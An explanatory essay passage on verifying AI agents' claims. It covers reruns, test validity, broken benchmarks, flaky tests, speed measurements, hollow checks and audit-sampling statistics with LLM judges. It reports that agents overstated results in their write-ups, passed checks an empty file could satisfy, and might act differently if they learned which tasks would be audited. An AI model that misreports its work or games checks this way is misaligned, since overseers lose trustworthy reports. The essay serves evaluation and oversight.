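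Expert review can answer questions that a rerun can't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering for two research questions, and researchers who had written unpublished papers on the same questions rejected both results. One expert called a conclusion "a huge leap" from the limited experiments behind it, an objection that would stand even if every number in the agent's paper were reproducible.

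Epoch AI, a research group, found similar exaggeration in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Among models that had not seen the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated these results. Checking the write-ups against the measured gain doesn't require repeating all of the agents' experiments.

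In a project where 936 agents each published a study, running the code and data revealed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that this happened at a journal one of the participating laboratories set up in the final week. It does not say how many flaws each method found.

Shen and colleagues provide the clearest figures from reruns. They began with 188 research projects by an automated system, each of which was supposed to include a report and its code. They excluded 92 projects, 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable and 13 because the code or the report was missing. Outsiders can often rerun only part of what agents publish, and that part may not be typical.

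In the other 96 projects, the researchers compared the code with the report and reran the experiments. The reported results were reproducible in 33. The remaining 63 include projects that wouldn't run or lacked a necessary file, so they were not all false. In one of them, the report gave an image quality score of 32.24, but the rerun produced 30.66. The full experiment could not run because the file that should have held the trained model was a web page, so Shen and colleagues classified the project as blocked rather than contradicted.

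They also tested how well automated auditors could reach these verdicts. Their own system, ReAgent, correctly judged whether the results were reproducible in 87 of the 96 projects. The general coding agent Codex, using the same language model, did so in 76. In one case, Codex ran a simplified version of an experiment to save computing time and concluded that it couldn't verify a reported improvement. ReAgent ran the full version and got the reported number. When an agent performs the rerun, its verdict is another work report, so a team should check that the agent ran the intended command.

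Combining the reruns with the comparison of code and report gives four groups:

| | Code consistent with the report | Code inconsistent with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Results reproduced | 25 | 8 |
| Results not reproduced | 43 | 20 |

Inconsistencies appeared in 24% of the projects whose results were reproducible and 32% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common were code that did not match the method in the report and test data that had leaked into training. In one project, the report credited an improvement to a particular technique, but the code used another. Rerunning that code could reproduce the reported number without revealing that the explanation was wrong.

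## What a successful rerun leaves unproved

A check is reproducible if it gives the same result every time someone repeats it under the same conditions, and valid if that result shows what people take it to show. A test suite that passes on every rerun is reproducible, but repeating it can't show whether passing means the feature works. Gorinova and colleagues use a distinction from social science between a construct, such as "solves the bug", and its operationalisation, the way someone measures it. A rerun repeats the measurement, including any mistake in its design.

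### One mistake in both the code and the test

Suppose a web shop is holding a 20% sale and also gives members 10% off. The owner wants the member discount to apply to the sale price, so a member should pay 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 for a coat that normally costs 100. The agent assumes the discounts add up to 30%, so its function returns 70 and its test expects 70.

A passing test shows that the code returns the value the test expects. It shows that the code is correct only if that value is also correct. An outside script can confirm the match a thousand times in clean environments without checking the expected value. Here, the correct price for a member during the sale is 72, but the test expects something else. The agent's other tests correctly expect 90 for a member outside the sale and 80 for a non-member during it, so the suite looks sensible. A few prices worked out by the owner would expose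 the error.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how often such errors survive. They collected faulty solutions to programming tasks from five models, leaving out any that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests. The models then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A test counted as detecting a fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone.

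Both sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines of code on average, so a coverage report would not have distinguished them. Tests often used an input that exposed the fault but expected the wrong answer. In a Java example from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), the code compares two kinds of text object with a method that returns false even when the text is the same. The model treated this result as correct and wrote a test that required it.

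Even the tests written from the description missed three quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues deliberately chose hard-to-detect faults, and their models were mostly small or old, so these rates don't apply to current agents. But asking for tests in a new conversation takes little effort, and it helped all five models.

A separate reviewer model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the agent's. Suppose an agent gets 20 tasks in 100 wrong. A reviewer that misses 30% of those errors leaves six undetected. If the reviewer tends to misread tasks the same way the agent does and misses 90%, 18 remain. Testing the reviewer with planted errors unrelated to these shared misreadings would not reveal the weakness.

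*Bounded Loops* cites related work in which one instance of a model handed work to another. In 90% of the missions where at least one instance failed, both did. If each had failed independently in 20% of missions, the figure would have been 11%. Part of the overlap may come from the handover itself, since the second instance starts from the first one's mistakes. Using a different model reduced the overlap. Nobody in that work measured an agent against a checker written by the same model, and *Bounded Loops* treats this as an open problem.

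Shared assumptions can also make a check reject good work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that judge whether a task has been solved. Depending on the model, these programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless look-up the task allowed. The sample solution it wrote to test its program also left out the look-up, and the program then rejected all nine valid solutions.

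### Faults in public benchmarks

Tests from outside the agent avoid this common origin but can have their own faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of a widely used coding benchmark. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. A pass that comes from memory is reproducible, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new bug.

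OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the number at 200 (27.4%). A review by software engineers, with five looking at each task, put it at 249 (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults in the other 445.

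Most kinds of fault make good work fail. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and some task descriptions leave out a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour. False successes occur when a test covers too little of the feature, so that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review identified it in 4.1%.

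The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a perfect score on all the others would give only 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be complete solutions, but the tests can't show which.

The program that reads test results can also be wrong. Yin and colleagues had to drop all 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the benchmark counted skipped tests as passes.

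### Patches that maintainers would not merge

A patch (a proposed change to the code) can pass sound tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 were included to check whether the tests wrongly reject good work, which they did for one of 27 issues. The maintainers did not know whether a human or a model had written each patch.

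Reviewers also disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions. To measure this noise, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a mergeable patch 68% of the time and never accept an unmergeable one, an observed rate of 34% means that 50% of the patches were mergeable.

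The published figures imply roughly these averages:

| | Share of all attempts | Share of patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 56% | 100% |
| Accepted by a maintainer | 21% | 37% |
| Accepted, adjusted for noise | 31% | 55% |

A little under half of the patches that passed would not have been merged, even after the adjustment. METR puts the gap between the pass rate and the acceptance rate at 24.2 percentage points with the adjustment and 34.9 without it. If maintainers sometimes accept a patch they shouldn't, the adjusted acceptance rate is too high and the real gap is wider.

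Reviewers rejected some patches over style or a project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. A team that only wants to know whether a bug is gone can reasonably ignore the complaints about style. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

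The study also provides weak evidence of drift. The pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate. If this difference is real, the tests were becoming a worse guide to what maintainers want. But its standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

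Running more tests catches some of the errors that a successful rerun misses. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8% of patches that had passed a benchmark failed other tests written by the projects' developers. The study also found that 29.6% behaved differently from the human solution, though that doesn't always mean they were wrong.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for example because it depends on timing, random values or a network connection. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects are flaky. Agents may add to the problem. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a program that looks for risky patterns flagged tests written by agents about 1.4 times as often as tests written by people, mainly for random values and careless use of files.

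A tiny failure rate per test adds up. If each of 200 tests fails on correct code once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others, the whole suite fails with probability

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A team should doubt a single failed rerun more when the agent's claims are usually true. Suppose a rerun of the test suite wrongly contradicts 2% of true claims and catches 90% of false ones. If 800 of 1,000 claims are true, the rerun contradicts 180 false claims and 16 true ones, so 8% of its contradictions are wrong. If 980 are true, it contradicts 18 false claims and about 20 true ones, so more than half of its contradictions are wrong.

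Repeating the run helps, but the rule for combining the results matters. The table compares correct code that fails 2% of runs with code that has a real intermittent bug and fails 30% of runs:

| Rule | Correct code wrongly contradicted | Buggy code wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 2% | 70% |
| Up to three runs, one pass is enough | 0.0008% | 97% |
| Three runs, at least two must pass | 0.1% | 78% |
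| Three runs, all must pass | 5.9% | 34% |

Retrying until the suite passes almost eliminates false alarms, but it also hides nearly every intermittent bug. A team can partly avoid this trade-off by running the suite several times on the version before the agent's change. If the old version fails about as often as the new one, the change probably didn't cause the failures.

These calculations assume that each run is an independent draw. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that flakiness depends on the environment as well as the test, and an environment can stay the same across runs. If the machine has too little memory, all three runs may fail. Repetition removes random error, but a test that expects 70 when the correct value is 72 will be wrong every time.

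Rare failures also take many runs to find. *FlakyGuard* (2025) describes how researchers at Uber ran tests already known to be flaky 1,000 times each to record a failure. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) cites an earlier project that ran whole test suites 10,000 times. Even 10,000 runs have only about a 63% chance of catching a test that fails, on average, once in 10,000 runs.

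### Claims about speed

A single run cannot confirm or refute an agent's report that "this is now 5% faster", because running times vary with the processor, the memory and whatever else the machine is doing. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested how stable such measurements are. They took the official reference patches, the speed improvements that agents must try to match, for 740 tasks from three benchmarks and ran each patch in three rounds on each of four types of cloud machine, for 12 results per task.

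| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Patch faster than the original code in all 12 results | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Patch meets the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54% | −0.03% | −56% |
| Typical variation between results (standard deviation) | 3.8 points | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |

SWE-Perf did worst, although its measurements varied least, because most of its improvements are so small that slight variation can make them look like slowdowns. Such variation would not hide the effect of a patch that halves the running time. But if a patch really saves 1% and results vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, about one result in four will show no saving.

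Whether a speed claim holds up in a rerun also depends on its wording. For GSO, 91 patches were "faster than before" everywhere, but only 39 met the benchmark's own rule everywhere, which generally requires at least 1.2 times the original speed on every selected test. A team that wants to rerun a speed claim should therefore specify the size of the improvement, the workload and the machine in advance.

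Averaging many runs on one machine reduces random variation but can't show how the code behaves on another. It also doesn't fix a poorly chosen workload. SWE-Perf times a project's ordinary unit tests, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these may barely use the code that the patch speeds up. Timing such a test more precisely would give a reproducible number that has little relevance to users.

### How a check becomes hollow

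A check can lose its value without anyone editing it. Suppose someone corrects the discount test in the web shop so that it expects 72, and the agent repairs the function. Three months later, an agent writes a new pricing module and connects the checkout to it, but leaves the old function in place. The test still calls the old function, so if the new module gets the discount wrong, customers will pay the wrong price and every rerun of the test will still pass.

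This kind of decay produces drift even when reruns are fully independent. Suppose 80% of changes are good throughout the year and good changes always pass, but the suite catches 80% of bad changes in January and only 50% in June. The share of changes that pass rises from 84% to 90%, although the work has not improved.

Other checks are flawed from the start. *Bounded Loops* describes a check on a set of accounts that required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty file meets both conditions, so an agent could have passed by deleting the accounts. Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for the names of law reports on its reference list, so it missed made-up cases from any other report. The paper's tests found 47 defects in checks that had already passed review.

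After repairing the checks, the researchers ran them on 171 files that they had emptied or overwritten with filler, and the checks rejected every one. They then damaged files in a new way, removing the content but keeping the structure. The unchanged checks accepted 14 of these 60 files (23%, interval 14% to 35%). One accepted a data-processing agreement that had all the required headings and nothing under them. A team that tests its checks on damaged files should therefore keep changing how it damages them, because a perfect score on familiar kinds of damage may only mean that someone has already fixed the checks to catch them.

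### Linux programs that passed their tests

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* shows how much several layers of checking can miss. Shafique, Miller and Heymann had Claude Opus 4.8 rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, without access to the originals. Agents turned each manual into a feature list and a set of tests before writing any code, and added public tests where these existed. A fresh agent then audited the program against the manual and sent it back for repairs until the agent found nothing missing.

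The hardest case was make, a program that builds other software by working out which commands to run and in what order. The agents' version passed all the tests they had generated and went through more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this by trying to build the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, including the database PostgreSQL. Adding the missing features took about another week.

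In less, a program for reading text files, eleven command-line options did nothing. They remained that way through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests (99.7%) passed. A rerun would presumably have reproduced that pass rate. The design document had identified the scrolling mechanism that several of these options needed, but the agents never built it.

Tests from the original projects were valuable but not sufficient. In the text-search program grep, the agents' tests, four audits and the original project's test suite all failed to detect a missing option. The manual, the original tests and the original program's behaviour sometimes disagreed, and a human then had to choose which was correct. Audits could also introduce errors. Because of a mistaken audit finding, an agent made grep reject negative limits on the number of matches, which the manual defines as "unlimited".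 The change was reversed in the next audit.

The researchers also fed the finished programs large amounts of random input. The programs were typically as reliable as the human-written versions, and often more so, with fewer memory errors but more endless loops. Random input is good at finding crashes and hangs, but it wouldn't reveal an option that silently does nothing, so the programs could do well on this test despite the eleven dead options.

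### Why reruns are still worth doing

Reruns are still worth the effort despite these limits. They rule out invented results, results from an old version and reports that leave out the failures, and there is little point in debating whether the 212 tests are good if they don't all pass. In most of the cases above, the problem lies in the check, so the remedy is a better check or a more varied set of them.

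Reruns also let a team correct its metric later. METR was able to have maintainers review old patches because someone had saved them. A team that keeps its commits and environments, and not just the agent's closing messages, can likewise write a better test in June, run it on January's work and recalculate both months on the same basis.

A team adding a check should choose one that fails for different reasons than its existing checks. Suppose the current tests miss 30% of bad changes and a new check misses 40%. Only 12% of bad changes get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 30% still do if the new check misses everything the tests miss. Tests by a different author, real workloads and occasional human review are more likely to catch bad changes that the current tests miss than another hundred tests from the same agent. Each added check also brings false alarms. If two unrelated checks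 each fail on correct code 2% of the time, together they will contradict about 4% of true claims.

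## Estimating the true success rate from a sample of reruns

A team that can't rerun every task can correct its reported success rate by rerunning a random sample. Accountants call this audit sampling, and they use it because checking every entry in a large company's books would cost too much.

### Correcting a reported total

Suppose agents report 920 of 1,000 tasks as done. The team picks 100 of the 920 at random, reruns them and finds that 82 of the reports hold. The estimate of v, the share of success reports that hold, is then 82%, which gives

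920 × 0.82 ≈ 754

true successes, assuming for now that the other 80 tasks all failed. The dashboard shows 92%, but the estimated success rate is about 75%.

A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a share p estimated from n reruns, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.038

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which is 7.5 percentage points here, or 69 of the 920 tasks. The team can therefore report an estimate of 754 true successes, with an interval from 685 to 824. Intervals built this way include the true value for about 95% of samples.

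The formula assumes that the sample comes from an unlimited supply of reports, but the team has checked more than a tenth of the 920. The finite-population correction multiplies the margin by √((920 − 100) / (920 − 1)) ≈ 0.945, which reduces it from 69 tasks to 65. The team should use this narrower interval to estimate how many of these 920 reports are correct, and the wider one to estimate how reliable the agents are in general.

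The formula also fails when reruns confirm nearly every report. If all 100 reruns confirmed their reports, the standard error would be zero, implying certainty that no report was false. But if 3% of all reports were false, a sample of 100 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. So 100 confirmed reports show only that fewer than about 3% are false, at roughly 95% confidence.

### Tasks that agents did not report as done

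If the other 80 tasks had all succeeded, the total would be 834 instead of 754, and rerunning more of the 920 wouldn't show how many of those 80 succeeded. Auditors have the same problem with missing entries. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for audit sampling, says that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales might start from shipping documents instead. A software team should draw its sample from the list of tasks it assigned, because an agent's status file may leave some out.

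Suppose the team also runs the checks on whatever the agents left behind for 20 of the 80 tasks, and 5 of them turn out to work. That suggests another 80 × 0.25 = 20 successes, for a total of 774. The margin for this group is about 15 tasks. Margins from separate samples combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(69² + 15²) ≈ 71

So 20 extra reruns settle most of an uncertainty of up to 80 tasks and widen the calculated margin by only about two.

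Missed successes can be common, as they were under LoopSkill's strict evidence rules. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human reviewers found 47 successes that a benchmark had scored as failures. Counting them raised GPT 5.5's success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 points, depending on the setup.

### How many reruns it takes to notice drift

A sample of 100 is enough to show that 92% is far too high, but it is a poor way to detect changes from month to month. Suppose v falls from 82% to 75%, as in the earlier two-month example. The number of reruns needed in each month is roughly

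n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.82 and p₂ = 0.75, the team needs about 540 reruns in each month. With 100 a month, it would detect the fall less than a quarter of the time.

Because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, larger changes take far fewer reruns to detect. Detecting a fall from 82% to 68% takes about 146 reruns in each month. For a seven-point fall, most teams would do better to compare quarters than months, though they would learn of the problem later.

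Finding a single false report takes fewer reruns than measuring a change in the rate of false reports. If 2% of reports are false, the chance that n random reruns include at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 149. Such a sample can show that false reports exist, but one false report in 149 is weak evidence of whether the rate is 1% or 3%.

A 95% confidence interval becomes less reliable if a team recalculates it after every rerun and stops once it looks decisive. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 series of checks with up to 3,000 tasks each. Ordinary 95% intervals, recalculated after every task, contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the series. A confidence sequence, a kind of interval designed for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%, but it was wider. It is simpler to fix the number of reruns in advance.

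### Conditions for a fair sample

The team should choose the sample only after the reports and the code are final. If people know earlier which tasks will be rerun, they may supervise those more closely, and an agent may find the list in its files. The results would then reflect work done under unusual scrutiny.

Every report also needs a chance of being selected. Picking the tasks that are quickest to rerun would leave out large features, where false reports may be most common. Taking ten tasks from each of ten projects usually gives less information than drawing 100 tasks separately, because tasks in the same project tend to succeed or fail together. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 40 code repositories with ten tasks each. An analysis that treated the tasks as unrelated wrongly found a difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, compared with 3.5% for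 one that accounted for the grouping.

Dropping the tasks that won't run can undo the correction. If 10 of the 18 unconfirmed reports were of this kind, leaving them out would raise the estimate from 754 true successes to 838. Replacing them with tasks that do run has much the same effect. The audit sampling standard from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) requires auditors to count an item as an error if they can't test it in any suitable way. PCAOB is more flexible. It lets auditors leave the missing items if counting them as errors wouldn't change the conclusion, and says they should otherwise look for other evidence. It also asks auditors to consider why the evidence is missing, which seems good advice when an agent's work won't build.

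### When the rerun makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that each rerun gives the right verdict, but flaky or weak tests can produce both false passes and false failures. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), a rule-based checker put web agents' success rate 8.6 points below the experts' figure, and an LLM judge put it 7.9 points above.

If a team knows how often its reruns make each kind of mistake, it can correct for them with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening. Let a be the probability that a rerun confirms a true report (its sensitivity) and b the probability that it contradicts a false one (its specificity). The share of reports that the reruns confirm, q, includes both true reports and false ones that slipped through:

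q = a·v + (1 − b)(1 − v)

Solving for v gives

v = (q + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The table applies this to the 82 confirmations in 100 reruns, treating a and b as known exactly:

| Quality of the rerun | a | b | Corrected v | True successes among the 920 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 82% | 754 ± 69 |
| Slightly flaky, fairly thorough | 98% | 90% | 82% | 753 ± 79 |
| Slightly flaky, weak tests | 98% | 50% | 67% | 613 ± 144 |

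In the middle row, the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. In the last row, half of the false reports pass the rerun, so the same 82 confirmations imply about 140 fewer successes. The margin also doubles because the correction divides the sampling error by a + b − 1, which is 0.48. If a + b − 1 were zero, a rerun would be as likely to confirm a false report as a true one, and no correction would be possible.

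Estimating a and b is the hard part. Someone has to examine a sample of true and false reports far more thoroughly than the rerun does, and errors in these estimates carry over into the corrected success rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HIV testing. A rapid test was positive for 5.3% of a group of pregnant women, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because the study used to estimate the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV. A team that has examined only a handful of false reports would have the same problem.

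### Adding cheap labels to a few trusted ones

Suppose an LLM judge can quickly assess every success report, but the team has the resources to rerun only 100. Statisticians use the term double sampling for combining a quick, fallible measurement of every item with a slower, reliable measurement of a random subsample. The team uses the reruns to estimate the average error in the judge's verdicts, then corrects the judge's overall figure by that amount.

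Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, generalise this idea to many kinds of estimate. For a mean, their formula is what survey statisticians know as the difference estimator. Let f be the judge's verdict on a report (1 for true, 0 for false) and Y the verdict of the rerun. With n rerun reports and N others,

v̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ − (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − Yⱼ)

The first sum covers the N reports that only the judge has seen, and the second covers the n reruns. The 95% margin is

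1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

The second term removes the judge's average error, however large, so the method doesn't require an accurate judge. But the margin without a judge is 1.96 × √(Var(Y)/n), so when N is large, adding the judge narrows the interval only if its errors vary less than the true outcomes do.

Two invented judges show the difference. Both give verdicts on the 100 rerun reports, of which 82 hold, and on the other 820.

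| | Careful judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| True reports accepted | 80 of 82 | 79 of 82 |
| False reports accepted | 3 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Agreement with the reruns | 95% | 85% |
| Share of the other 820 accepted | 84% | 90% |
| Corrected v | 84% − 1% = 83% | 90% − 9% = 81% |
| True successes among the 920 | 764 ± 46 | 745 ± 71 |

The careful judge reduces the margin from 69 tasks to 46. Without it, reaching that margin would take about 220 reruns. The lenient judge makes the margin slightly wider. It agrees with the reruns 85% of the time, only three percentage points more than a judge that accepted every report without reading it.

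A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. With unlimited data, this is never worse than ignoring the judge, but with few reruns it can be, because the team has to estimate the weight from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPI++ beats the reruns alone only if the correlation between judge and truth exceeds a level that depends on the number of reruns. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the squared correlation, ρ², should be at least 0.4 for a judge to be worthwhile, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The careful judge has a ρ² of about 0.68 and the lenient one about 0.16. Arawjo's software also does not report statistics from fewer than 15 trusted labels.

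The same quantity determines how many reruns a judge can save. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study that needs n* trusted labels without a judge still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, however many verdicts the judge gives. Detecting the seven-point fall takes 540 reruns without a judge and would take at least 170 with the careful judge. Since the judge has only 920 reports a month to read, Kim's formula gives about 285.

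A team can reduce the number of trusted labels it needs a little further by rerunning a larger share of the kinds of task where the judge is least reliable. It must then weight the results, so that a task with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 tasks. In Kim's examples, the reduction is at most 13%, and often much less.

### Results with real coding agents

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested these methods on 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's tests as the source of trusted labels. The methods were used to estimate whether a new version of an agent was better than the previous one. With 80 labelled tasks, adding an LLM judge narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%, about as much as labelling another nine tasks. Two versions of an agent solve mostly the same tasks, so the comparison depends on the few where they differ, and a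 judge is useful only if it is right about those. A comparison between two months of ordinary work involves different tasks, so a judge might help more there.

A judge's error rates can change when the agent changes, so measuring them once and reusing them in the Rogan–Gladen formula every month, with no further reruns, can give misleading estimates. In Li's data, correcting a new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the error of the comparison from 3.8 points to 19.5, far worse than no correction. The judges had not changed, but they accepted a larger share of failed patches from more capable agents. A team that relied on old error rates could therefore mistake a change in the judge's accuracy for a change in the agents' work.

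Ameur and colleagues found the same weakness in a partly simulated comparison of four agents. When they corrected every agent's score with the same pair of error rates, scores were still off by up to 24.5 points, and the ranking was wrong in all 250 attempts. Combining the judge's verdicts with fresh random checks of each agent's work kept every agent's average error below 0.3 points.
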